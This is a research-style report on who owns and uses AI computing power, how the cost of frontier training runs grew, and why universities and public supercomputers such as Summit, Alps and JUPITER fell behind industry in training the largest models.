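Chip sales give more complete figures on ownership. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* starts with estimates of how many AI chips Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei have supplied, then divides the chips among buyers using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and news reports. It converts each chip into H100-equivalents by comparing its top speed in 8-bit arithmetic with that of an Nvidia H100.

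Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of this computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. These five American companies are called hyperscalers because of the size of their data centres. An earlier Epoch AI estimate put their share lower but showed a similar rise, from about 60% to about two-thirds.

Google is by far the largest owner of AI hardware. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) credits it with about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world total, mostly in chips it designed. Chinese companies together own just over 5%, less than any of the leading American hyperscalers. That figure excludes smuggled chips and computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

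Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that chips located in the United States account for about 72% of the computing power delivered since 2022, and chips in China for about 10%.

Most of the owners that Epoch AI identifies in the remaining 29% are also companies, including xAI, Chinese firms and smaller cloud providers such as CoreWeave, so industry's total share is above 71%. The data have no separate category for governments or universities, so the public share cannot be calculated from them.

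Epoch AI counts chips when their makers record the sale, which can be months before anyone switches them on. It also assigns rented computing power to the cloud company that owns the chips, not to the customer. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore barely appear among the owners, although they are two of the largest users.

### Who uses them?

OpenAI used more computing power than any other AI lab at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's central estimates, but Google DeepMind was so close behind that their order is uncertain. The estimates cover research, training and inference (running finished models for users). The last column below assumes that 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation worldwide.

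| Lab | Median estimate, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Approximate share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 4% |

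The quality of the evidence varies between labs. OpenAI has disclosed the electrical capacity of the data centres it uses, 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI estimates the number of chips from this by assuming a mix of chip models. SpaceXAI does most of its computing at two well-documented sites in Memphis, so its interval is narrow. DeepMind's interval is wide because Google does not say how it divides its chips among the lab, its cloud customers and its other products.

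To get the intervals, Epoch AI draws the uncertain inputs at random many times and takes the middle 90% of the results. It acknowledges in *AI Chip Users* (2026) that choosing the ranges for those inputs involves some guesswork.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) concludes that these five labs together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The median estimates in the table, which Epoch AI published four months later, add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Their share depends on how quickly buyers put new chips to work:

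- If all 20 million H100-equivalents sold by then were running, the five labs used about 31%.
- If installation takes three months, 16 million were running and the labs used about 38%.
- If it takes six months, 12 million were running and they used about 51%.

"Less than half" is therefore likely but not certain. The total would also rise if it included the chips that cloud companies use to run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers. Epoch AI thinks these chips could add as much as about 5% of the world total, but the labs do not control them.

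Much of the rest probably goes to smaller AI developers, companies running open-weight models, and AI work other than language models. Google and Meta both use large numbers of chips for recommender systems, which choose the posts and advertisements people see. Outside estimates suggest that Meta split its chips about evenly between recommender systems and frontier AI in mid-2025.

The labs also use only part of their own share to build models. In 2025, OpenAI split its computing roughly evenly between research and serving users. Even so, each of the five labs had more than twice the number of H100s needed to complete a training run the size of GPT-6 Astra's in 100 days, which is about 275,000.

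### The labs' share is probably rising

OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, or roughly fourfold a year. The world's total stock of AI compute grew about threefold in 2025. If two labs began with 20% of the total and kept growing a third faster than the rest of the world, their share after *t* years would be:

20% × 1.33^t

The labs' share of world supply would reach about 40% after two and a half years and more than 80% after five. Epoch AI offers this as an illustration, not a forecast. As their share approached 100%, the labs could grow only as fast as chip makers expanded production.

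Figures from late 2026 are consistent with companies holding a rising share. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The computing power of the chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown more slowly, by about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

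The labs' computing power may not grow at the same rate as their spending. Chips become about 30% more cost-effective each year, which would make computing power grow faster than spending. But the price of renting a chip rose by around 30% in early 2026, which would have the opposite effect. The labs probably increased their share of computing power in 2026, but these figures do not show by how much.

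A lab can also keep ownership of its chips while a competitor uses them. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's first Colossus data centre, equivalent to about 300,000 H100s, and part of the second.

### Labs and cloud companies

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of the 33 models on Epoch AI's list, or 58%, which supports the claim that a few private labs dominate the largest training runs. Estimates of chip use support it less strongly, because the five largest labs together probably used well under half of the world's AI compute.

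Ownership of AI chips is concentrated differently, in the companies that build data centres. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle are three of the five largest owners but made none of the 33 models. OpenAI and Anthropic made 13 of the models but own almost none of the chips they use. Google owns the most chips, runs a leading lab and rents computing power to Anthropic, a direct competitor. Meta also owns chips and runs a lab, but it has no cloud business.

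The 80% private share of supercomputer performance supports only the claim that companies as a whole have overtaken the public sector. It doesn't measure how ownership is divided among those companies.

Universities and governments can still use company-owned hardware by renting it from the same cloud providers that the labs use. But they would be competing for chips with customers such as Anthropic, which by late 2026 was spending at a rate of almost $40 billion a year.

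## Why did universities and governments fall behind?

Lack of money only partly explains why universities stopped setting records. When Google took the record from Oxford in September 2014, each team had trained its model on a single computer. From 2018 the US government owned a machine that could have beaten the record in an afternoon. Besiroglu and colleagues list four possible reasons for the gap between companies and universities: funding, engineering staff, access to computing clusters, and the kind of research each side prefers. The relative importance of these factors has changed over time.

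### What a record run costs

One way to price a training run is to work out how much value the hardware loses while the run is using it. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, assume that chips lose about 28% of their value each year as newer ones do the same work more cheaply. For short runs, this gives:

hardware cost ≈ value at the start × 0.32 × years of use

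"The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models" found that the cost of the largest training runs, including electricity, had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016 (90% confidence interval 2.0 to 2.9). It estimated that GPT-4 cost $40 million to train.

Their data start in October 2015, but the formula also works for earlier runs. Oxford trained VGG16 on four graphics cards that cost about $1,000 each when new, for roughly two and a half weeks:

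$4,000 × 0.32 × (17.5 ÷ 365) ≈ $60

Electricity and the rest of the computer would have added to this, but the total was probably no more than a few hundred dollars. AlphaGo Lee needed the equivalent of about 210 Nvidia K80s for a month. At about $5,000 each, the K80s would have cost over $1 million to buy, but they would have lost only about $28,000 in value during the run.

Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours and cost $490 million. It got the same cost whether it used rental prices or added the hardware's loss of value to the cost of electricity.

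| Run | Year | Estimated cost of final run | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 2014 | $60 | Loss of value of four graphics cards |
| AlphaGo Lee | 2016 | $28,000 | Loss of value of equivalent hardware |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | $4.6 million | Outside estimate from rental prices |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | $40 million | Cottier and colleagues |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | $490 million | Epoch AI |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | $920 million | Grok 4's cost per FLOP |

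The last figure is probably too high because OpenAI used newer chips. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* reports that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100. Even so, the figure is close to the trend Cottier and colleagues found, which pointed to a billion-dollar run by the start of 2027.

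These costs cover only the final training runs. Cottier and colleagues assume that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times as much compute as its final run. They also estimate that pay for research staff, including company shares, made up 29 to 49% of the total cost of developing four models, among them GPT-3 and GPT-4.

### Grants and company budgets

A single research group could have paid for a record training run in the mid-2010s, but not by the early 2020s. A European Research Council grant for an established researcher is normally worth up to €2.5 million over five years. In 2016, that would have bought the hardware for AlphaGo Lee. By 2020, it would have covered little more than half the cost of GPT-3's final training run, and by 2023, less than a tenth of the cost of GPT-4's.

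Governments could have afforded a record-setting training run for longer than universities could. The US National Science Foundation spends about $9 billion a year across all fields. GPT-4's final training run would have cost less than half a percent of that, although GPT-6 Astra's might have cost a tenth.

Governments spent far less on AI than companies did. US government agencies outside defence allocated $1.5 billion to AI in 2021, about as much as Google's parent company, Alphabet, spent on DeepMind alone in 2019. In October 2026, Fortune reported that Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending for the year, more than twenty times the National Science Foundation's budget. Amazon's figure includes warehouses and data centres for ordinary cloud customers, so only part of it relates to AI, and an even smaller part to training models.

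Companies can spend so much partly because they earn money from customers. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, 1.8 times its compute and infrastructure expense of $8.9 billion. That expense was about the size of the National Science Foundation's annual budget. Investors also provide money long before customers do. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the total that Anthropic has raised at $141 billion, with $131 billion still on hand.

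A university has no comparable way to recover the cost of training a large model. Grants pay for research, and funders usually expect the university to publish the results. A university could sell access to a model, but it would then need the staff, hardware and customers of a software company. OpenAI began as a nonprofit and set up a company because it faced much the same problem.

Owning the hardware also makes each run cheaper. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware used to train GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy, twenty times the amount they attribute to the training run itself. A company can use the same chips afterwards to train other models or serve customers. A university that bought them for one run would have to find other uses for them or lose most of the money. It could rent chips instead, but Cottier and colleagues found that cost estimates based on public rental prices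 were, on average, about twice as high as those from their own method.

But before GPT-3, companies set records because they were willing to subsidise the research, not because customers were paying for it. Google, for example, could pay for AlphaGo out of its advertising profits.

### The chips academics can use

Most academics have access to only a few chips. In April 2024, *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun et al., 2024) surveyed 50 researchers at 35 institutions, about 60% of them PhD students. Respondents could typically use one to eight GPUs for days at a time, and the better-equipped could use them for weeks. Only 10% had access to H100s, then Nvidia's newest data-centre chips.

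A researcher with eight A100s for four weeks could perform:

8 × 3.12 × 10^14 FLOP/s × 0.4 × (28 × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP

That is slightly more than DeepMind used for AlphaGo Lee eight years earlier. Training GPT-4 on the same eight chips would take about 670 years.

Respondents could rarely rent more chips, since 85% had no budget for cloud computing. Khandelwal and colleagues note that a machine with eight A100s cost less than $200,000 to buy but about $650,000 to reserve from Amazon for five years. Two-thirds of respondents rated their satisfaction with their institution's computers at three out of five or lower, and some complained of waiting days for a GPU. Large training runs require jobs that run across several machines, but the local cluster did not support these for 41% of respondents.

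Khandelwal and colleagues also tested how much more academics could train with the chips they had. Pythia-1B, a billion-parameter language model, originally took three days to train on 64 GPUs. With better settings, they estimated that four A100s could train it in 18 days, using about a third of the GPU time. RoBERTa, which narrowly missed the record in 2019, would take 50 days on eight A100s. With careful engineering, academics can therefore come close to matching a record-sized run from several years earlier, but not a current one.

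The survey is small, and it reached people through word of mouth, Twitter and academic Slack channels, so researchers frustrated with their equipment may have been more likely to answer. Respondents also reported what one person or project could use, though a university may own hundreds of chips that no single project can use at once.

In the NeurIPS comparison, which has a broader base of 2,333 papers from 2021, teams with industry authors reported hardware five times as powerful. But a fivefold gap is far too small to explain why the largest academic models were less than a hundredth the size of industry's. A few companies must also have been concentrating their hardware on single runs, which universities were not doing.

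Universities also differ in their resources. Ahmed and Wahed (2020), in *The De-democratization of AI*, compared AI conferences with other computer-science conferences, using 171,394 papers from 57 venues. They treated AlexNet's 2012 victory as an unexpected event and estimated how many papers each group of institutions would have published without it. Large technology firms published 44 more papers a year at each AI conference than estimated, and universities in the world's top 50 published 40 more. Universities ranked 201 to 300 published 14 fewer.

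Ahmed and Wahed attribute part of this divergence to unequal access to compute. But the top universities also attract more of the best researchers, which could produce a similar pattern. Their results also show that a university can excel at publishing AI research without training the largest models.

### Engineers and PhD students

Large runs need people whose main job is to keep the hardware working. Software must divide the model across many chips, keep those chips supplied with data, and recover when some fail. Meta trained OPT-175B, a language model about the size of GPT-3, on roughly a thousand chips. Hardware failures forced the engineers to restart the run by hand at least 35 times in two months.

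Universities seldom employ such engineers. Besiroglu and colleagues point out that machine-learning PhD students often work alone or in small teams. Each student needs a thesis and papers that show their own contribution, so it is risky to spend a year on the networking for a model with dozens of authors. The VGG16 paper had two authors and the paper on the Google system that beat it had three, but the GPT-3 paper had 31.

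Pay makes it harder for universities to compete. Cottier and colleagues assumed in their cost estimates that the median member of a frontier lab's research staff cost about $330,000 a year, including shares, taxes and benefits. At that rate, a team of 30 full-time staff would cost about $10 million a year, roughly four times the entire European grant.

Many researchers have moved to companies. The share of new AI PhDs from North American universities who went into industry rose from 21% in 2004 to almost 70% in 2020. Large firms also hired 180 faculty members from these universities between 2004 and 2018, according to a count cited by Ahmed and Wahed. That is only about 12 a year, but when a professor leaves, the university could also lose a research group and the students that group would have trained.

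Ahmed and Wahed suggest that experienced researchers matter especially in deep learning because the field still poorly understands why it works. Much of what these researchers know comes from practice and isn't fully conveyed in papers, so a company that hires one gains knowledge its rivals can't easily copy.

Better computers and interesting problems also attract researchers to industry, so the hardware gap may cause some of the movement. A university that raised salaries without buying more chips would probably still lose people.

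### Why nobody set a record on Summit

Summit, the US government machine that was the world's leading AI supercomputer in 2019, cost about $200 million in 2025 dollars, according to Pilz and colleagues. But no one used it for a record-setting training run.

It was fast enough to train GPT-3 in less than a week. Assuming that all 27,648 of its V100 chips were available and reached 25% of their top speed:

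27,648 × 1.25 × 10^14 FLOP/s × 0.25 ≈ 8.6 × 10^17 FLOP/s

3.14 × 10^23 FLOP ÷ (8.6 × 10^17 FLOP/s) ≈ 4.2 days

The 25% figure is a judgement based on two earlier projects. In 2018, a team led by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and Nvidia used almost all of Summit to train a network that finds extreme weather in climate simulations, and sustained about 29% of top speed. In 2019, Nvidia reached about 24% when it split a language model across 512 V100s. Training GPT-3 on Summit would have taken ten and a half days at 10% of top speed and just over two and a half days at 40%.

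The record was even easier to beat when Summit opened in June 2018. Facebook held it with a training run of 8.7 × 10^21 FLOP, which Summit could have matched in less than three hours.

Public supercomputers divide their time among many users, which could make a record-setting training run difficult. The Department of Energy awarded about 60% of the time on its Summit supercomputer through an annual competition called INCITE, which supported a few dozen projects a year in fields such as astrophysics, materials science and climate research. Researchers applied about half a year before their time began. A job could run for at most 24 hours, then had to return to the queue.

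Training GPT-3 on Summit would still have been possible. The final run would have taken about 1.2% of Summit's time for a year, less than the 1.5% each project would have received if 40 had shared the INCITE time equally. The experiments beforehand would have required more time, but a successful application for a large project might have covered them. A tenth of Summit could have done the final run in six weeks, and the software could have saved its progress and restarted each time the job reached its time limit.

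Money was not the obstacle either, because the government had already bought Summit. A four-day run would have used up less than $1 million of the machine's value by the depreciation formula.

Software was a greater obstacle. A model the size of GPT-3 does not fit in one chip's memory, and Nvidia and Microsoft published their main tools for splitting such models only in 2019 and 2020. A national laboratory would have needed engineers to adapt those tools to Summit, and such engineers were scarce. But the record-setting models of 2018 and early 2019 were much smaller, so this obstacle does not explain why no one tried to beat those records.

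The most likely explanation is that few researchers with access to Summit wanted to train very large language models. Applicants had to explain what scientific question their project would answer. Before January 2020, when OpenAI published evidence that language models improve predictably with more compute, a proposal to train a much larger one just to see what it could do would have looked weak beside a climate simulation. Summit's users wanted AI for scientific work such as the weather project, which used almost the whole machine to analyse climate data.

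Besiroglu and colleagues argue more generally that a small improvement in a well-studied task can be worth a lot to a company with millions of users, while academics get more credit for a new idea. They found that in the 25 largest areas of machine learning between 2012 and 2021, a 10% rise in compute-related words in abstracts was associated with a 1.73% fall in the share of papers from academic-only teams. The same pattern could appear whether academics chose other topics or left a topic because they could no longer afford it.

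In a 2024 survey by Khandelwal and colleagues, most academics said they would run more expensive experiments if they had the hardware. But wanting more than eight GPUs is very different from wanting to train the world's largest model, and only 17% reported pre-training even models with fewer than a billion parameters.

Public institutions sometimes agreed to large training runs when researchers asked. In 2022 an international collaboration used a French public supercomputer to train BLOOM, a language model slightly larger than GPT-3, but GPT-3 was two years old and training a model of that size was no longer close to a record. Summit, a US government supercomputer, had also fallen behind by then. Training GPT-4 on it would have taken about nine months, using the whole machine.

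### Why physics has large public machines

Physicists persuaded governments to pay for much larger projects than Summit. The Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN, cost roughly $5 billion to build, mostly from public funds. Thousands of physicists work on each of its two largest experiments, and papers with several thousand authors are normal. So high costs and large teams don't by themselves make a project impossible for academics.

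Particle physicists agreed that they needed a collider because they could not answer some of their main questions without higher energies, and no company was going to build one for them. But in the 2010s many AI researchers doubted that progress would come from scale, and those who believed it would could join a company that already had the computers.

The collider also stays useful for much longer than a computing cluster. CERN's member states approved it in 1994, it first circulated protons in 2008, and CERN plans to run it until about 2041. AI chips that lose 28% of their value a year would be worth about 1% of their purchase price after 14 years, the time it took the collider to go from approval to first protons. A government that wanted to keep the training record would have to buy a new machine every few years, each much more expensive than the last.

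Pilz and colleagues estimate that the hardware in xAI's Colossus cost $7 billion, more than the collider, and that hardware costs for leading AI supercomputers have grown 1.9-fold a year. Budgets for the government projects that once dominated supercomputer rankings rose only slowly.

Public funding for physics also has limits. In 1993 the US Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, a larger accelerator under construction in Texas, after its projected cost rose. The country had already spent about $2 billion on it, and the scientists involved broadly agreed on what they wanted.

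### Which explanation fits the timing?

Differences in funding explain the gap best in the last few years and least well in 2014, when Oxford's and Google's training runs were both cheap. Google's researchers didn't need private data that year either, since they trained on a public collection of English and French sentences.

Hiring is a much better explanation for how industry took the record in 2014. In March 2013 Google bought a start-up that had no product and whose only employees were Geoffrey Hinton and his students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, who had made AlexNet at the University of Toronto. Eighteen months later, Sutskever was the lead author of the translation system that took the record from Oxford. DeepMind also recruited both of VGG16's authors. Companies were therefore hiring some of the people most likely to set records while training runs were still cheap.

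Access to hardware mattered even before 2012. When Google set its record in 2007, it already had the computers and text for its search engine, and it could use the result in its translation service. No university had all of these, although the individual machines were ordinary. Ahmed and Wahed argue that before 2012 researchers mostly used the same general-purpose computers and competed on ideas, which describes everyday research well but not Google's record.

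Between 2014 and 2019, lack of interest was probably the main reason universities and governments fell behind. In December 2014, Google raised the record to about 25 times VGG16's compute. A university could have matched that with around 33 K80s running for a month, which would have cost about $165,000 to buy. There is no sign that any university tried, and researchers had good reasons to work on other things. For example, Microsoft's ResNet-152 won the ImageNet competition a year later through better design rather than more compute. Hiring by companies may have contributed to the lack of interest, since researchers who wanted to train very large models could do so more easily there.

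Cost became a barrier in its own right around 2020. GPT-3's final run cost more than most research groups could hope to raise, and three years later GPT-4's cost nearly ten times as much. Poleg, in *The price of the frontier*, finds another roughly tenfold increase since GPT-4 in Epoch AI's estimates for the most expensive run to date. By the time GPT-3 showed what a record-sized run could produce, universities that had taken little interest in such runs when they were cheap could no longer pay for one.

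## How large a run can a university, nonprofit or government make today?

The largest known training run outside industry used less than 1% as much compute as GPT-6 Astra. It produced Apertus, an open language model from a group of Swiss public institutions. In 2022 and 2023, the largest runs outside industry used between an eighth and a fifth of the record amount of compute.

| Model | Developer | Date | Training compute (FLOP) | Record at the time (FLOP) | Share of record |
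|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libratus | Carnegie Mellon University | Aug 2017 | 5.5 × 10^20 | 6.6 × 10^21 | 8% |
| BLOOM | BigScience, Hugging Face | Jul 2022 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 2.7 × 10^24 | 14% |
| GLM-130B | Tsinghua University | Aug 2022 | 3.5 × 10^23 | 2.7 × 10^24 | 13% |
| Falcon-180B | Technology Innovation Institute, Abu Dhabi | Sep 2023 | 3.8 × 10^24 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 18% |
| Apertus 70B | Swiss public institutions | Sep 2025 | 6.7 × 10^24 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 1.3% |
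| Olmo 3 32B | Ai2 | Nov 2025 | About 2 × 10^24 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 0.4% |
| Apertus 1.5 70B | Swiss public institutions | Oct 2026 | 7.6 × 10^24 | 9.4 × 10^26 | 0.8% |
| K2-Horizon 32B | MBZUAI, Abu Dhabi | Nov 2026 | 4.6 × 10^24 | 9.4 × 10^26 | 0.5% |

The first four estimates are Epoch AI's. The others come from the developers or from their published model sizes, data and hardware.

The gap narrowed until 2023 and has widened since. In the three years from Falcon-180B to Apertus 1.5, the largest training compute total outside industry doubled, while the overall record rose about 45-fold. The earlier narrowing is less certain because if the older, higher estimates for DeepMind's Go programs are right, Libratus used about 0.4% of the record compute rather than 8%.

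### Who paid, and whose machines they used

Several of these runs depended on companies. Libratus, a program that beat four professional poker players in January 2017, did not. It worked out its strategy on Bridges, a supercomputer in Pittsburgh that the US National Science Foundation (NSF) had paid for. (It used no neural network, so it is an odd comparison with the others.)

BLOOM was trained on Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer, under a grant of computing time worth about €3 million. But the company Hugging Face coordinated the project, and Epoch AI lists Hugging Face as a developer. Zhipu AI, a start-up founded by Tsinghua University researchers, sponsored the computing for the university's GLM-130B. The Abu Dhabi government funded the institute behind Falcon-180B, the non-company model that came closest to the record. The institute rented up to 4,096 A100 chips from Amazon to train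 it.

Ai2 is a nonprofit research institute in Seattle that Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen set up. *Olmo 3* (2025) gives an unusually full account of what its 32-billion-parameter model took. About 56 days passed between the start of training and the evaluation of the finished model, on a cluster of 1,024 H100s. At $2 per chip-hour:

1,024 × 56 × 24 × $2 ≈ $2.75 million

At 40% utilisation throughout, those chips would have performed about 2.0 × 10^24 FLOP. The real total is probably lower, since part of the time went to post-training and evaluation, and the team lost at least a day of reinforcement learning to unstable hardware. In August 2025 the NSF and Nvidia promised Ai2 $152 million for open models and the computers to train them, with Nvidia contributing slightly more than half.

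MBZUAI, a university that the Abu Dhabi government founded, released six models in November 2026. According to *K2-Horizon* (2026), the largest has 375 billion parameters but uses only about 23.6 billion for each token. A smaller model that uses all its parameters for every token therefore took more compute. It has 32.2 billion parameters outside the layers that convert tokens to and from numbers, and its pre-training data came to 22 trillion tokens:

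6 × 32.2 billion × 22 trillion ≈ 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Mid-training on 1.9 trillion more tokens, an intermediate stage with more carefully chosen data, would bring the total to about 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP. The same calculation for the 375-billion-parameter model gives 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP. Pre-training all six models took about 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, so the whole family used less than 1% of GPT-6 Astra's compute.

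These models are less far behind in ability than in training compute. The K2 team compared its largest model with four open-weight models from around the same time, and it came first or second on most tests of coding and agentic work. It also beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra on one test of tool use. Its main weakness was expert-level science. But other models generated about 10 trillion tokens of the pre-training data, and K2-Horizon's total doesn't include the compute used for those models.

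Public institutions can also start from a company's open-weight model and train it further. Epoch AI puts the Saudi government's ALLaM 70B at 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, but about three-quarters of that went into Llama 2, the Meta model on which it builds. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory did the same in 2025 with Intern-S1, a scientific model. It started from Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, which had taken 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP, and added training on 5 trillion tokens. With about 22 billion active parameters in the language model, that comes to:

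6 × 22 billion × 5 trillion ≈ 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP

The laboratory therefore did about an eighth of the work itself. Its earlier model, InternLM, from July 2023, took 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP, but the company SenseTime was a partner. None of these Chinese models is close to the record.

### How the Swiss did it

Apertus shows what a public supercomputer can do when its operators give one project priority. ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) led the project, and CSCS granted it time on Alps, its supercomputer in Lugano. Alps has 10,752 Nvidia GH200s, each combining an H100-generation graphics chip with an ordinary processor. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) report in *Apertus* that the larger model, with 70 billion parameters, was trained on 2,048 to 4,096 of them over several months. Training it on 15 trillion tokens took 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP and about 6 million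 chip-hours, which would cost $12 million at Ai2's price of $2 per chip-hour.

The 6 million hours leave out failures, downtime and the slow early stages. Hernández-Cano and colleagues estimate that a repeat of the run on 4,096 chips would realistically take about 90 days, or 8.8 million chip-hours. The chips themselves were faster than that suggests. At full scale each processed 723 tokens per second, so with no interruptions:

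15 trillion ÷ (4,096 × 723 × 86,400) ≈ 59 days

A third of the 90 days would therefore go to interruptions and other overheads.

Many of the problems arose because the supercomputer was built for other kinds of science. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) describes slow storage and an unstable network between the chips. A fault in the graphics driver made performance erratic, and one in the operating system crashed machines. The engineers had to fix these with Nvidia and the supercomputer's manufacturer, HPE, before training ran smoothly.

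CSCS also set aside part of Alps, about 6,000 chips, as a separate cluster for machine learning, so engineers could postpone software updates there without holding up other users. It raised the limit on a single job to 48 hours, twice the limit on Summit, and kept spare machines ready to replace any that failed. Each job queued the next one, which resumed from the last saved copy of the model.

A year later, the team extended the model instead of starting again. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) added about 2 trillion tokens of text, images and audio. If compute per token stayed the same, this raised the total by 9 × 10^23 FLOP, to 7.6 × 10^24. Even so, the model's share of the record fell from 1/74 to about 1/120, because the record has grown faster.

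### How long would a record run take?

Apertus used less than half of Alps, and Europe has a larger public machine. The time a run would need is:

time = training compute ÷ (chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation)

Isambard-AI, Britain's largest AI supercomputer, has 5,448 GH200s. The maker advertises 989 trillion FLOP per second for each, but *Democratizing AI* (2025) cites a simple benchmark that reached only 82% of that speed. For a run the size of Grok 4's at 40% utilisation:

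5,448 × 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s × 0.4 ≈ 2.16 × 10^18 FLOP/s

5 × 10^26 FLOP ÷ (2.16 × 10^18 FLOP/s) ≈ 2.3 × 10^8 seconds ≈ 7.4 years

JUPITER, at the Jülich research centre in Germany, has about 24,000 of the same chips and would need about 20 months. The table extends the calculation to other public machines and to GPT-6 Astra, assuming that one project has the entire machine.

| Machine | Chips | Compute in 100 days (FLOP) | Time for Grok 4's run | Time for GPT-6 Astra's run |
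|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI, Britain | 5,448 | 1.9 × 10^25 | 7.4 years | 14 years |
| Alps, Switzerland | 10,752 | 3.7 × 10^25 | 3.7 years | 7 years |
| JUPITER, Germany | About 24,000 | 8.2 × 10^25 | 20 months | 3.1 years |
| El Capitan, United States | 44,544 | 1.5 × 10^26 | 11 months | 20 months |
| Solstice, United States (planned) | 100,000 | 7.8 × 10^26 | 2 months | 4 months |

El Capitan's chips come from AMD and are about as fast as GH200s. It is mainly used to simulate nuclear weapons, so its owners are unlikely to spare it for 20 months. Solstice would use Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which each perform about 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP per second.

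The 40% is generous once downtime counts. Over the 90 days that Hernández-Cano and colleagues consider realistic for Apertus, average utilisation comes to:

6.74 × 10^24 ÷ (4,096 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 90 × 86,400) ≈ 21%

At that rate, matching Grok 4 would take JUPITER about three years and Isambard-AI nearly 14. A second attempt would probably go better, because the Swiss engineers have published their fixes.

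The largest training run that JUPITER could complete in 100 days is between 4 × 10^25 and 8 × 10^25 FLOP. That is six to twelve times the compute used to train Apertus and about as much as was used for Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which set the record in December 2023. A European public run on that scale is possible now, but it would use less than a tenth of the compute of the current record.

Company sites are growing much faster than public ones. Epoch AI found that the computing power of the world's largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. When JUPITER opened in September 2025, the largest site had the computing power of about 300,000 H100s, and JUPITER was about 8% as large. By late May 2026, Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio had reached 760,000, making JUPITER about 3% as large. JUPITER could complete roughly one GPT-4-scale run a month, whereas Lee counted 23 a month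 for one Microsoft site in December 2025.

### American programmes

The main American programme that provides computing to academics divides it among many users. In 2023 a federal task force recommended a National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) that would cost $2.6 billion over six years. Congress did not fund it on that scale. The NSF instead began a pilot in January 2024, using time on existing government machines and donations from companies. Nvidia pledged $30 million in computing and software, and Microsoft $20 million in cloud credits. Researchers and teachers at American institutions apply for a limited allocation on a particular system.

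The pilot is becoming more permanent. In September 2026 the NSF created an operations centre for it, which UC San Diego and UT Austin will run together (Jamison, 2026, *NSF Creates Operations Center for AI Research Resource*). A month earlier the NSF had announced a separate $100 million programme for state and regional computing hubs, starting with ten (Bennet, 2026, *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure*). It wants the hubs to widen access for researchers, students and educators. The $100 million is about a fifth of the estimated cost of Grok 4's final run. Divided equally, it would give each of the ten hubs $10 million, less than the Apertus run would cost at $2 an hour.

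The Genesis Mission, run by the Department of Energy, can use much larger machines. President Trump launched it by executive order in November 2025. Under the order, the department is to join the supercomputers and data of its 17 national laboratories into one platform and train scientific models and AI agents on it. In December 2025 the department announced more than $320 million for the work. The laboratories choose problems in fields such as fusion, materials and biology, so the mission does not aim to train a general-purpose language model of record size.

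Still, the government's planned hardware could be enough for a record run. In October 2025 the Department of Energy announced two machines for Argonne National Laboratory, Solstice with 100,000 Blackwell chips and Equinox with 10,000. PC Gamer put the number of Blackwell chips behind GPT-6 Astra at more than 100,000, so Solstice is the only public project with hardware comparable to that of a current record run.

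However, these public machines depend partly on private companies. Nvidia and Oracle are building Solstice with the department in a partnership that relies on industry investment. In a similar deal for two machines at Oak Ridge, the department provides the site, AMD and its partners provide the machines and capital, and both sides share the computing time. A laboratory that wanted to use such a machine for four uninterrupted months would have to persuade both its commercial partners and its other scientists.

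### Europe and Britain

JUPITER cost €500 million, including its operation. The EU paid half, and the German federal government and the state of North Rhine-Westphalia paid a quarter each. The EU allocates its half of the computing time through competitive calls in which experts review each proposal, and German bodies allocate the rest. A project would therefore need the agreement of both the EU and the German bodies to use the whole machine for even a few weeks.

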